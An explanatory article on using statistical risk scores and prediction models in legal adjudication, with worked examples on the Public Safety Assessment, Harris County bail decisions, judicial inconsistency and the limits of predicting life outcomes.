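# Using statistical prediction in adjudication that turns on social, emotional or cultural judgment

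## Adjudication, human judgment and statistical prediction

Adjudication means making a binding decision in an individual's case under rules or standards. The adjudicator may be a judge, a tribunal member, a parole board or an official. A statistical prediction is an estimate about one case computed from patterns in many recorded cases. Adjudicators use such predictions most often in criminal justice, where courts and parole boards receive risk scores, which are predictions of a person's future conduct expressed as points, a category or a probability. These decisions also depend on how the adjudicator understands the person's conduct, feelings and background.

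In *R v Taylor*, heard in the High Court of New Zealand on 29 May 2026, Justice Grice (2026) had both kinds of material to consider when sentencing a man whom a jury had found guilty of raping two women. The judge had to choose between a fixed prison term and preventive detention, under which he would stay in prison until the Parole Board thought it right to release him. He was already serving 16 years for sexual offences against children and young people. The judge had his criminal record, risk estimates from a psychologist and a psychiatrist, letters of remorse, and an account of a childhood of abuse, constant moves and, from the age of 14, homelessness.

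The letters called for emotional judgment, which means working out what a person feels and whether the feeling is sincere. The judge found the remorse "equivocal" and gave no reduction for it, because it came late and the offender had put the victims through a trial. The psychologist found no sign of deeply held regret, while the psychiatrist recorded him saying that he would take the offending back if he could. It may be getting harder to tell whether an apology is sincere. In an arson case in Christchurch, according to ABA Journal's *Judge skeptical over remorse of defendant who used AI to write apology*, Judge Tom Gilbert asked two AI tools for a letter of remorse and concluded from the results that the defendant's own letters were also AI-generated.

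Social judgment concerns what conduct means within a relationship. Justice Grice compared the case with an earlier one in which the offender had threatened to kill his victim. This defendant had made no such threats, but the judge thought this made little difference, given the coercive and abusive environment he had created at home. Cultural judgment concerns how a person's community and history bear on what he did and what he may become. New Zealand law requires the court to consider that background and allows a reduction where it helps to explain the offending. The judge took 10 per cent off, reducing the term from twelve and a half years to eleven years and three months, and later cut it to six years so that the total of 22 years stayed in proportion. The psychiatrist thought that the man's exploration of te ao Māori, the Māori world, might give him a more secure identity and so lower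 his risk.

The Static-99R test put the man's chance of reoffending within ten years at 12.1 to 15.9 per cent. The VRS-SO test put it at 38.3 to 51.4 per cent if he had no meaningful treatment. The psychiatrist warned that he could not state the probability that any individual would reoffend. Justice Grice accepted that the man had a tendency to commit serious offences, but did not choose between the two estimates. The judge refused preventive detention, mainly because treatment had barely begun and a court could still order supervision after the man's release.

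### How a risk score is built

American courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. It is the easiest score to examine because its developer, a philanthropy now called Arnold Ventures, has published every weight.

The designers first choose a recorded outcome, the event in the data that the tool will predict. The PSA predicts three. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) defines failure to appear as a missed hearing to which the court responded with a warrant or something similar, a new criminal arrest as any arrest during release, even by summons, and a new violent criminal arrest as an arrest for a violent offence. All three are entries in court or police records, which omit crimes that nobody reports and include arrests of innocent people.

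The developers of the Public Safety Assessment gathered nine datasets with 1,515,051 cases. They kept the 746,525 in which the defendant was released at some point before trial, because a defendant who stays in jail cannot miss a hearing. *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*, a background paper on the tool, counts 960 candidate factors in those files, of which the developers kept nine. They also tested facts that an official can get only by interviewing the defendant, but these did not improve the predictions, according to a fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019). The tool therefore does not use employment, housing, mental health or drug use. It also does not use race, ethnicity or geography, as the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) points out.

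To find the weights, the developers fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for yes-or-no outcomes:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the probability of the outcome, each x records whether a factor is present, and the computer picks the b's that best fit the past cases. Raising e to the power of b gives the factor's odds ratio, the amount by which its presence multiplies the odds. An odds ratio of 2 turns odds of 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) into 1 to 2 (33%). The developers then rounded the odds ratios to whole points. The resulting score matches the regression less closely, because it adds points where the regression multiplies odds ratios, but one of the developers told the Stanford researchers that the aim was to make scoring easier and more widely applicable.

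| Factor | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current offence is violent and person is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
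| Prior violent convictions (1–2 / 3 or more) | – | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Failures to appear in past two years (1 / 2 or more) | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 | – |
| Older failure to appear | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Maximum | 7 | 13 | 7 |

For example, a 21-year-old man is arrested for theft while another charge is pending. He has one misdemeanor conviction and missed one hearing last year. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) gives him 7 points for new arrest, which convert to 5 on a six-step scale, and 4 points for failure to appear, which convert to 4. In the development data, on the original scales, 48% of people with that arrest score were arrested again, and 31% of people with that appearance score missed a hearing.

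The violence score works differently, because the court sees only whether a flag is present. The designers set the threshold, the score at which a case counts as high risk, at 4 points. The man in our example scores 2, so he has no flag. If the police had arrested him for assault, he would score 4 and have one. The Stanford fact sheet gives the rate of new violent arrests at each step of the score in the development data. The rate was 3.9% at step 3, just below the threshold, and 4.3% at step 4. Even at the top step it was 11.1%, so a judge who takes the flag to mean that violence is likely has misread it.

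The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) produces three scores, which Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids courts to merge into one. The PSA does not recommend release or detention. According to the same organization's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, recommendations come from a locally written table that matches scores to conditions of release, and the judge makes the final decision.

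### Additive scores, machine learning and language models

Most deployed tools give fixed weights to a short list of facts and add them up. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on criminal risk assessment and found only one working tool built with modern machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Public arguments about "AI in the courts" are therefore very often about tools that resemble a score sheet.

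In an additive score, youth adds the same two points whatever else is in the record. A machine-learning model can learn that youth matters a great deal with one type of charge and hardly at all with another. The PSA has one such combination, violence and age 20 or younger, but its designers added it by hand. The Pennsylvania tool is a random forest, a machine-learning model that combines the answers of many decision trees, each a chain of simple questions about the case. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report mixed evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older methods. This may be because machine learning gains most from rich data such as images or text, while criminal records offer a few plain facts.

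Language models, the systems behind chatbots, technically belong to the same family, but they learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, so they can process the apology and the psychologist's report as written. A language model will also produce a figure if asked for the probability that a defendant will reoffend. Unlike a PSA score, however, that figure isn't based on a count of past cases unless somebody has separately fitted and tested such answers against recorded outcomes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think these models might be useful for drawing on clinical reports, but expect new doubts about what the models would be measuring.

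A simple statistical tool can still be closed to outside inspection. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, call a formula interpretable when its factors and weights are open to view, and a black box when it is too complicated to understand or its owner keeps it secret. Outside reconstructions suggest that COMPAS, a widely debated commercial risk tool, is roughly additive, but its owner documents little of how it works.

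### Measuring a prediction

Suppose a tool sorts twenty released defendants into three categories and the court later learns who was arrested again. The figures are invented.

| Category | Stated probability | People | Arrested again | Not arrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Medium | 40% | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| High | 60% | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Six of the twenty were arrested, so the base rate, the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs, is 30%. If only the High category counts as high risk, the tool produces two false positives (people marked as high risk who were not arrested) and three false negatives (people not marked as high risk who were arrested). Lowering the threshold to include the Medium group reduces the false negatives to one but raises the false positives to five. Which threshold is better depends on how bad it is to detain someone needlessly compared with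 releasing someone who offends. The table doesn't measure that, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi rightly call the choice of threshold normative.

The share of correct predictions is a poor guide to how useful a tool is. With the higher threshold, the tool is correct for 15 of the 20 people. Marking nobody as high risk would be correct for 14. The lower threshold is also correct for 14, but it identifies five of the six people who were arrested. The problem gets worse as the outcome becomes rarer. If fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a tool that never predicts reoffending is correct more than 95% of the time.

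Researchers therefore prefer the AUC, which needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. The people in the table form 84 pairs of one arrested and one unarrested person. The arrested person has the higher score in 54 pairs and the same score in 21, so the AUC is 64.5/84, or 0.77. This is somewhat better than the 0.64 to 0.73 that one review found for American pretrial tools.

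Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. It is perfect here because the arrest rates, 10% in the Low group, 40% in the Medium and 60% in the High, match the stated probabilities. Halving every stated probability would leave the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but the probabilities would then be half the observed rates. If all twenty people were instead given the overall arrest rate of 30%, the tool would be calibrated but would not distinguish between them. A judge who reads a percentage needs calibration above all, but few validation studies report it.

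Even two well-calibrated tools can give different estimates for the same man, because each estimate is a rate among people who resemble him on the facts that tool records, and the tools record different facts. This explains some of the psychiatrist's caution in *R v Taylor*. It may also explain some of the gap between the two estimates in that case, though the second also assumed no meaningful treatment.

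### Three separate questions

In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's comparison of the tool and the judge, the tool computes its prediction, f(X), from recorded facts, X, alone. The judge sees X and also private information, U, meaning relevant facts missing from the data, such as expressions of remorse or a gang tattoo. Distracting cues, ε, such as demeanour or the judge's own fatigue, also affect the judge's prediction, which is therefore g(X, U, ε). In reaching a decision, the judge may also weigh aims beyond prediction, such as retribution and deterrence.

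The study by Manchanda and colleagues gives an idea of how much lies outside X. They tried to reproduce the bail decisions of 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, with small decision trees. Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of decisions fitted none of the good trees. When the researchers read the hearing records for a sample of these decisions, every one was explained by an error in the data, a charge outside the county, or a detail of the case that the magistrate had mentioned and the database lacked. So some of what the tool misses is private information and some is bad record-keeping. The other decisions mostly followed simple rules, but this finding is less informative than it sounds, because the magistrates refused release on a personal bond in 82.5% of cases and a rule of always refusing would already match most decisions.

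Private information does not necessarily make a judge better than a statistical model, because judges are also inconsistent. On similar cases, the same magistrates repeated their own earlier result 76% of the time, and two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. This unwanted variation is called noise. U and ε are also harder to separate in a courtroom than in theory. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count remorse as information and demeanour as distraction, but a judge reads remorse partly from demeanour.

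This set-up leads them to ask whether the tool predicts its outcome, whether it predicts better than the judge, and whether giving the judge the prediction improves the judge's decisions. They compare this sequence to drug trials, which test basic safety first, then compare the drug with current treatment, and then measure its effect on patients. Psychologists have long disputed the second question under the name of clinical versus statistical prediction.

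A tool can pass the first test and fail the second, because a judge who uses U well may predict better still. Results on the second test also vary by tool. In one simulation that they review, a machine-learning model chose whom to release better than New York judges had. In another study, the PSA's recommendations misclassified more defendants than judges deciding alone. A tool that passes the second test can still fail the third, since judges may ignore good advice or follow it in the wrong cases. In the first randomized field trial of the PSA, judges who received its recommendations followed them about 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not receive them. But a tool that predicts worse than the judge may still help if its mistakes fall on different cases.

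All three questions can be answered only if someone can eventually record an outcome. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose criminal risk for their review partly because it has such an outcome, whereas the right size of a damages award is very hard to measure. Researchers could test the two risk estimates in *R v Taylor* against what happens to men with similar scores, but no later event will show whether 10 per cent was the right reduction for that childhood.

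## Separating what can be forecast from what must be judged

A court usually faces one large question, such as where a child should live or how long a man should stay in prison. Nobody can check a prediction against a question of that size. Before considering any tool, whoever is responsible should write down the legal test and the orders open to the court, and then break the decision into smaller questions of four kinds:

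- a present or past fact, such as whether a father hit his daughter
- a forecast of what will happen under stated conditions
- the effect of a possible order, meaning the difference between what would happen with it and without it
- an evaluative question about what is fair, deserved, reasonable or best

Questions of fact, forecast, effect and value can be told apart by asking what could show an answer to be wrong. Evidence, which may already exist, can show that a factual answer is wrong. A later event can do the same for a forecast, if someone records it. A claim about the effect of an order is harder to check, because the court makes only one order in each case and never sees what a different order would have done. Researchers have to compare groups of similar people who received different orders. No later event can settle an evaluative question. An appeal court may still reject the answer,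 but it has to do so by argument.

### A custody dispute and a sentence

Suppose two separated parents in France disagree about where their ten-year-old daughter should live. The mother might move to another city, and the father wants the girl to spend alternate weeks with each of them. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) sets out the applicable law. Under the Civil Code, the judge can fix the child's residence with one parent or alternately with both, and there is no default preference for either arrangement. The Code lists factors the judge may consider, including earlier arrangements, the child's wishes, the parents' capacities, expert reports and violence between the parents, but it assigns them no weights.

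Lawyers call this kind of provision a standard. A standard leaves its application to judgment, while a rule fixes the result once the court has found specified facts. Many provisions fall in between. Minnesota's custody statute lists twelve factors, forbids the judge to let any one of them decide the case, and requires detailed findings on each. The statute controls how the judge reasons but leaves the weighing to the judge.

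The table divides up this invented dispute and the real sentencing decision in *R v Taylor*.

| Kind of question | Custody dispute | *R v Taylor* | What could show the answer to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present or past fact | Has the father been violent to the mother? | Was the offender homeless from the age of 14? | Records, witnesses and other evidence |
| Forecast | Will the mother move within a year? | Will he commit another sexual offence within ten years of release? | What happens later |
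| Effect of an order | Would the girl miss less school living with her mother than alternating? | Would treatment and supervision make another offence less likely? | A comparison of similar people under different orders |
| Evaluative question | How much should the girl's own wishes count? | How much should his childhood reduce the term? | No later event |

Most of the difficulty comes from phrases that combine several questions. What the girl told the social worker is a question of fact, whether she will want the same thing in two years is a forecast, and how far a ten-year-old's wishes should bind her parents is a value judgment. Whether there was violence between the parents is also a question of fact, but the judge must then consider whether it will happen again, whether a particular arrangement would prevent it, and how much it should count even if it never recurs. A well-tested prediction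 of school absence would help answer very few of these questions.

In the sentencing case, "dangerous enough for preventive detention" combines a forecast of how likely the man is to reoffend with a judgment about how likely reoffending must be before the state may hold someone indefinitely. The two risk tests bear only on the forecast. The higher estimate assumed no meaningful treatment, so a court considering treatment also needs a forecast of his risk with treatment. The aims that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list alongside prediction also raise both kinds of question. Researchers can study whether a long sentence deters other men, because that is an effect of the order, but how much punishment this man deserves is a value judgment.

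Remorse is harder to classify as something to forecast or something to judge. Whether a man is sorry is a fact about the present, but there may never be any record that settles it. This means there may be no way to check the accuracy of a tool that is supposed to detect remorse, whereas a tool that predicts missed hearings can be checked against attendance records.

### Why a forecast of risk does not choose the order

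*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses two examples to explain the difference between a forecast and an effect. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast of rain, because everybody knows what an umbrella does. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know whether the patient will do better with it than without it, which a forecast of how ill the patient will become does not show.

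In this notation, Y(0) is the outcome without the order and Y(1) is the outcome with it. X again stands for the recorded facts, and E[ | X] means the average among people who share those facts.

risk = E[Y(0) | X]

effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X]

In a hypothetical example, people like defendant A miss a hearing 60% of the time if the court releases them without conditions and 55% of the time under supervision. For people like defendant B, the figures are 30% and 15%. Supervision would therefore prevent five missed hearings for every hundred people like A and fifteen for every hundred like B, even though A is the riskier defendant.

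Courts do allocate supervision by risk. For a time, Cook County in Illinois used a table that recommended supervised release, which there meant electronic monitoring, for defendants whose scores on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) passed a threshold. In estimates by Liu and colleagues, the monitoring seemed to prevent somewhat more missed hearings among higher-risk defendants, so ranking by risk had some use. But the average benefit was larger for white non-Hispanic defendants than for the other groups, and the benefit also seemed to vary among individuals at the same level of risk. The researchers warn that these estimates are not enough for firm policy advice. Closer surveillance can also make results look worse, because it uncovers more breaches of the release conditions.

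Predicted risk can be a poor guide to who will gain from help. One American programme required unemployed people to attend job services and training if a model predicted that they would claim benefits for a long time. Researchers studying the programme built a model that forecast this better than earlier models from other states, but the predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

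Detention before trial is closer to the umbrella example. A person in jail cannot flee to avoid a hearing or commit a burglary across town, so the immediate effect of detention follows almost directly from the forecast. This may be one reason researchers have so often studied prediction in bail decisions. But the forecast leaves out the person's loss of liberty and any effect of jail on what they do afterwards.

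The most reliable way to learn the effect of an order is to assign it at random. Where a court cannot do that, researchers have to compare past cases and assume that the recorded facts include everything that influenced both the judge's choice and the outcome. Liu and colleagues point out that this assumption may fail if judges acted on an unrecorded impression of the person's demeanour. Researchers also need past cases under each order they are comparing. If a court has always detained people with a certain record, researchers cannot learn from its files how such people would do under supervision.

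Even an ordinary risk score depends on the orders courts made in the past. Developers often train a tool on all earlier cases together, whether or not the people in them had supervision or other help, so the score predicts what happens under that past mix of orders. If the county has since introduced services that reduce rearrests, the score will overstate the risk. Buyers should therefore ask which order each forecast assumes, and preferably ask for a separate forecast under each order the court is considering.

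There can be good reasons to direct help or scrutiny to the people at highest risk, even if others would benefit more. Many people think the worst off should come first, and risk is much easier to estimate than benefit. Liu and colleagues accept these reasons but argue that giving riskier people more scrutiny needs a moral defence, and that nobody should simply assume it is efficient. Whether to prioritise people by risk is therefore an evaluative question.

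### What the Harris County bail decisions show

Statutes show where the law leaves room for judgment but not how judges use it, which past decisions can help reveal. Harris County, which includes Houston, is a useful example because its bail system has moved from a rule towards a standard.

Until 2019 the county set bail for misdemeanors by a schedule that started at $500 and rose in $500 steps based on the charges and the person's record. Hearings typically lasted a minute or two, and magistrates almost always kept to the schedule. A federal civil rights case then led to a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. Most people arrested for misdemeanors now go free promptly under a rule that requires no hearing. Six groups still go before a magistrate, including people accused of domestic violence and people charged with a new offence while on release. The magistrate can grant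 a personal bond, a promise to return with no money paid in advance. To require a secured bond instead, the magistrate must apply a standard and find clear and convincing evidence of a risk of flight or a danger to public safety.

Manchanda and colleagues began with 531,921 cases from 2020 to early 2025 and narrowed them to 22,361 with a full bail hearing and usable data. They then built small decision trees for the 21 magistrates. Each tree predicts whether the magistrate will grant or refuse a personal bond, using the answers to at most five yes-or-no questions in a row, such as whether the defendant is over 24 or has more than one earlier warrant.

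Several different trees may fit the same magistrate about equally well, so a single tree can be misleading. The researchers computed every tree that scored within 1% of the best one, which gave between 7 and 1,188 trees per magistrate. They called a decision unexplainable only if all of these trees predicted it wrongly. The share of unexplainable decisions ranged from 2% to 33% per magistrate and was about 18% across all magistrates.

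The researchers read 100 hearing records and found examples of each reason for a mismatch. On one form, someone had ticked the boxes for both types of bond. In another case, the magistrate knew that the defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, but the database did not include this. Two other men faced the same class of family assault charge. One had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, and the magistrate released him on a personal bond. The other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child, and the magistrate denied him a personal bond.

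The paper describes all of these cases as noise, which is fair for modelling, but for a court they are very different. The clerical error needs correcting, and a better database could include the missing custody record. The two assaults call for a judgment of how serious the violence was, and the offence code doesn't show the difference. The records are imperfect evidence because the reasons magistrates wrote down may not be the ones that actually moved them. The paper also gives no comparable count for the decisions that the trees did explain, which may contain just as many unrecorded details.

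After removing the unexplainable cases, the researchers fitted one tree to each magistrate's decisions. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions. The results were similar when the researchers gave granted and refused bonds equal weight, so the trees did more than predict refusal every time. However, the removed cases were ones that good trees got wrong, so the match looks better than it would on a magistrate's full caseload.

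The trees also differed from one magistrate to another. Age mattered for all 21, and the number of earlier warrants mattered for 19. Whether the defendant was African American was among the fifteen most useful variables in the trees for 12 of them. This does not prove that those 12 considered race, since race may stand in for something else in the file, but a court would want to know about it.

### Like cases and different magistrates

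To measure consistency, the researchers matched a case with two similar ones, one decided by the same magistrate and one by a different magistrate. They judged similarity mainly by offence, age and a few legally important facts. They drew about a thousand of these triplets for each pair of magistrates. Decisions in similar cases agreed about 76% of the time when the same magistrate made both and about 55% of the time when different magistrates made them.

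Manchanda and colleagues' comparison of 55% agreement to random guessing is doubtful, because two people who each refused a personal bond at the overall rate of 82.5%, without looking at the file, would agree about 71% of the time. The paper does not explain why the measured agreement is lower. Some magistrates with few cases may have been much more lenient. The gap between 76% and 55% is safer to rely on than either figure alone, because both come from the same triplets. Even so, some of the gap may reflect differences in the cases, since a model could guess from the file which magistrate had the case somewhat better than chance (12.7% balanced accuracy against an expected 4.8%).

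The findings best support using such models to show a court where it treats similar cases differently. The researchers looked for short descriptions of the cases on which two magistrates' models disagree. The models of Magistrates 4 and 9 disagreed in 94% of cases where the defendant was 24 or younger. The models of Magistrates 17 and 21 disagreed in 85% of cases where the defendant was charged with family assault and with a new offence while on release.

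A court can act on findings like these without using a model to make recommendations. It could pull the files for the youngest defendants, remove any clerical errors, and ask the magistrates whether they regard youth as a reason for release or as a sign of risk. Their disagreement is partly about a forecast, which the court could check against what released defendants went on to do, and may also be about how much allowance to make for youth. The magistrates might then agree on a rule or some guidance, or decide that the cases were different. At present, each magistrate seems to have turned the same standard into a personal rule, and defendants have no way of knowing which rule will be applied to them.

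Asylum decisions in the United States are a well-known example of the same problem. *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (Raman, Vera and Manna, 2022) summarises the earlier research. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that women judges granted asylum in 44% more cases than men did. A 2016 review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, also found large differences between judges after allowing for the court and the type of case. Courts assign cases to their judges at random, so over many cases, judges in the same court should see a similar mix. A lasting difference in their grant rates is therefore good evidence that the judge affects the outcome.

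Raman and colleagues analysed nearly 6 million immigration court proceedings, all charged before January 2022. Because no record shows which applicants should have received asylum, they compared each decision with others involving the same nationality, court and five-year period. They scored each judge by how often other judges reached the same result in such cases. They scored each decision by how often such cases had the opposite result under a different political climate.

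These comparisons are weaker evidence than the differences in grant rates, because the data don't include the strength of each claim. Suppose that 40% of applicants from one country have good claims and that every judge recognises them. Two applicants chosen at random would still get the same result only 52% of the time, because the other 48% of pairs would have one good claim and one bad one. The data are therefore not enough to support the paper's conclusion that most of the variation comes from politics and the judge rather than the merits. The paper's main figure, 58.54% of the variation, is also unclear, because the abstract attributes it to both measures together and a later passage attributes it to political climate alone.

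Zambrano looked for the same effect in custody cases, using 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on where a child should live. He trained some models on the past rulings of a single judge and another on rulings from many judges. The best single-judge model reached an F1 score of 92.85%, against 82.63% for the general model, which had 20 to 100 times as many examples. The F1 score falls both when a model misses a result and when it predicts that result incorrectly. The patterns learned from one judge did not carry over to others, which suggests that judges weigh the statutory list in stable but different ways. The findings may overstate these differences, because a language model extracted the facts from the rulings, and judges may describe the facts in a way that supports a decision they have already made.

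### Why the usual answer may be the wrong one

Predicting what a judge will do is different from deciding what the judge should do, but it is tempting to use a model that can do the first for the second. In a recent example of such prediction, Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a language model on briefs, lower-court decisions and oral arguments from United States Supreme Court cases in the 2010 through 2023 terms and tested it on the 2024 term.

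| Method, 2024 term | Votes predicted correctly | Cases predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| Always predicting that the Court will reverse | 65% | 73% |
| A website that pools human predictions | 81% | 76% |

The test covered fewer than sixty cases, so the model's lead over the human forecasters amounts to three or four cases. The human forecasters could read commentary and wait until just before the ruling, while the model's forecast was fixed at the end of oral argument. Its probabilities were fairly well calibrated, with an average error of about six percentage points. A lawyer deciding whether to settle could reasonably find such a forecast useful.

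A ruling can show that a model's forecast of the Court's behaviour was wrong, but not that the Court answered the legal question correctly. A judge, who has to answer that question, is therefore in a different position from the forecaster. Forecasting a ruling replaces an evaluative question with one about what certain people will do, and the change is easy to miss because both questions may be worded the same way. "Reverse, 80%" is an estimate of how the justices will vote. Whether the correlation behind that estimate could ever count as a reason for the ruling is a further dispute.

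Predictable outcomes do not show that the law is clear. Stiglitz found that the cases decided in June, often the most controversial of the term, were the easiest to predict, with 90% correct. He thinks this is because the justices divide along familiar lines, ideological and otherwise. In the asylum research, earlier models predicted 80% to 87% of grant decisions. Researchers have also tested irrelevant predictors, such as the weather and the previous day's football scores. If such predictors make a model more accurate, that is evidence of a fault in the decisions.

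Training a model on rulings from many judges can smooth out differences between individuals, which may be useful, but it keeps any mistakes the judges share. In the French rulings, the child went to live with the mother 67.3% of the time and with the father 22.3% of the time. This may reflect who had been caring for the children, or judges may have assumed too readily that mothers are better carers. A model that copies the rulings would reproduce the pattern in either case.

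Harris County's old bail schedule shows that a model can accurately predict decisions that are unjust. Magistrates almost always followed the schedule, so a model given the charge and the criminal record could have predicted their bail decisions almost perfectly. Most people could not pay, and many stayed in jail for that reason. A tool trained on those decisions would have kept recommending the practice that the county agreed to abandon.

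Stiglitz makes the same point with *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in public schools. Even Thurgood Marshall, who argued the case against segregation, doubted that a majority of the justices were ready to overrule the precedent that allowed it. A model trained on earlier decisions would probably have predicted that he would lose. If litigants rely heavily on such forecasts, they may settle or drop cases that would have let courts correct old law.

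Judges may also feel pressure to follow a confident prediction. In March 2026 Chief Justice John Roberts said that going against one might take "a great deal of courage". If judges gave in, their rulings would become data for the next model, which would then learn partly from its predecessor's forecasts and look more accurate as a result.

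## Checking that the outcome can be measured and predicted

Once a court has isolated a forecast that a later event could prove wrong, someone has to find a record of that event. Police, courts or welfare agencies usually kept the record for their own purposes, so it may not fit the court's question well. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) calls the outcome the decision maker cares about the "construct" and the outcome recorded in the data the "target". For COMPAS, the construct is pretrial risk, and the target is rearrest within two years or failure to appear in court. Similarly, one child-protection score predicts foster placement or repeated referrals, although the agency is concerned about maltreatment.

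### Arrest, conviction and offending

Studies measure "reoffending" using different records. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 36 studies. Some counted any new arrest, while others counted charges, convictions or returns to prison. Follow-up periods ranged from six months to more than ten years. Outcome measures in forensic psychiatry vary in the same way. Of the 50 studies in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, 28 used new convictions and five used criminal charges.

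Counting convictions instead of arrests excludes many innocent people, but it also misses offenders whom prosecutors could not convict. The same group will therefore usually have a lower conviction rate than arrest rate, although its behaviour is the same. A judge who reads a percentage like those in *R v Taylor* needs to know whether it is based on arrests or convictions.

Uneven policing causes a worse problem. Suppose courts release 1,000 people in each of two districts, and 300 in each commit a new offence. If police arrest half of the offenders in the first district and a quarter in the second, the rearrest rates are 15% and 7.5%, and a tool that learns from arrests will treat people in the first district as twice as risky. The PSA leaves out geography, but a person's record carries some of the same information because people in heavily policed areas collect longer records.

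More data won't necessarily help. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes a widely shared view that developers should use all the data they have, because each additional fact either improves the prediction or does no harm. In the two districts, however, adding a person's address would improve the prediction of arrest but worsen the prediction of offending. A validation study that also used arrests as its measure of offending would show a higher AUC and would not reveal the mistake.

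The problem is probably smallest for offences that victims usually report and largest for offences that police find by looking, such as drug possession. Missed hearings are easier to measure because the court can see who is absent. But courts record the same outcome for a man who fled the state, one who got the date wrong and one who, as in the Harris County case, was in custody elsewhere.

### People whom the court never released

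A court can observe reoffending only among the people it releases. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that, in general, the data for judging a new system come from the decisions the system is meant to improve. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also affects the PSA, whose developers had to leave out defendants who stayed in jail.

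Suppose 1,000 defendants have the same score. The court releases 700 of them, and 140 (20%) reoffend. If 120 (40%) of the 300 detained defendants would also have reoffended had they been released, the true rate for this score is 26%, but the files show 20%. A county that relied on the files and released everybody would expect 200 reoffenders and have 260.

The detained defendants could be riskier than their scores suggest, because judges know things that the database doesn't record. A magistrate who hears a defendant threaten a witness, for instance, will probably detain him. But if people stay in jail mainly because they can't afford bail, as many did under Harris County's old schedule, they may be no riskier than those who went home. The files alone don't show which is true. In the example, they show only that the reoffending rate lies between 14%, if none of the 300 detained defendants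 would have reoffended, and 44%, if all of them would have.

Differences between judges can narrow that range. Chicago Policy Review's *Risk Assessment Instruments as a Part of Bail Reform* cites research on New York City, where cases reach judges more or less at random. The most lenient fifth of judges had a release rate about 22 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth. Because both groups saw similar defendants, researchers can use the lenient judges' files to learn about some of the defendants whom strict judges would have detained.

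To continue the invented example, suppose strict judges release 700 of every 1,000 defendants and 140 reoffend, while lenient judges release 900 of a similar 1,000 and 210 reoffend. The extra 200 releases led to 70 more reoffenders, a rate of 35%. This calculation assumes that the lenient judges would release everyone the strict judges would, which the previous section's findings on individual magistrates make doubtful. It also doesn't cover the 100 defendants neither group releases, who may be the ones the court worries about most.

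### How well researchers can predict what happens to people

Even a perfect record of an outcome would not make it predictable. The best-known test, the 2017 Fragile Families Challenge, used a long-running survey of American children born around 2000, mostly in poorer families and many to unmarried mothers. Researchers received data on 4,242 families from the child's birth to age nine and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, material hardship and whether a parent had lost a job.

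The organisers scored the predictions with R², which compares a model's errors with the errors from giving everyone the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from predicting the average)

Researchers submitted 160 models. A perfect model scores 1, and one that predicts no better than the average outcome scores 0. The best scores included 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for job loss (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025, *The Benchmarking Epistemology*). The winning models did only modestly better than a regression with four variables that an expert chose.

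*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) tested 484 outcomes from the same survey, because the original six might have been an unlucky choice. Cantrell and colleagues trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, chose the best on one part of the data and measured its performance on another. The separate data matter because the best of thousands of models will look good partly by luck on the data used to choose it.

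The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model predicted no better than the average would have. The most predictable outcomes were mostly physical or slow to change: whether the child's biological parents were married to each other (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). The median was 0.11 for outcomes about a parent alone and 0.02 for outcomes about the young person alone. How a ten-year-old will be doing at fifteen, which a family court may want to know, is therefore one of the harder things to predict.

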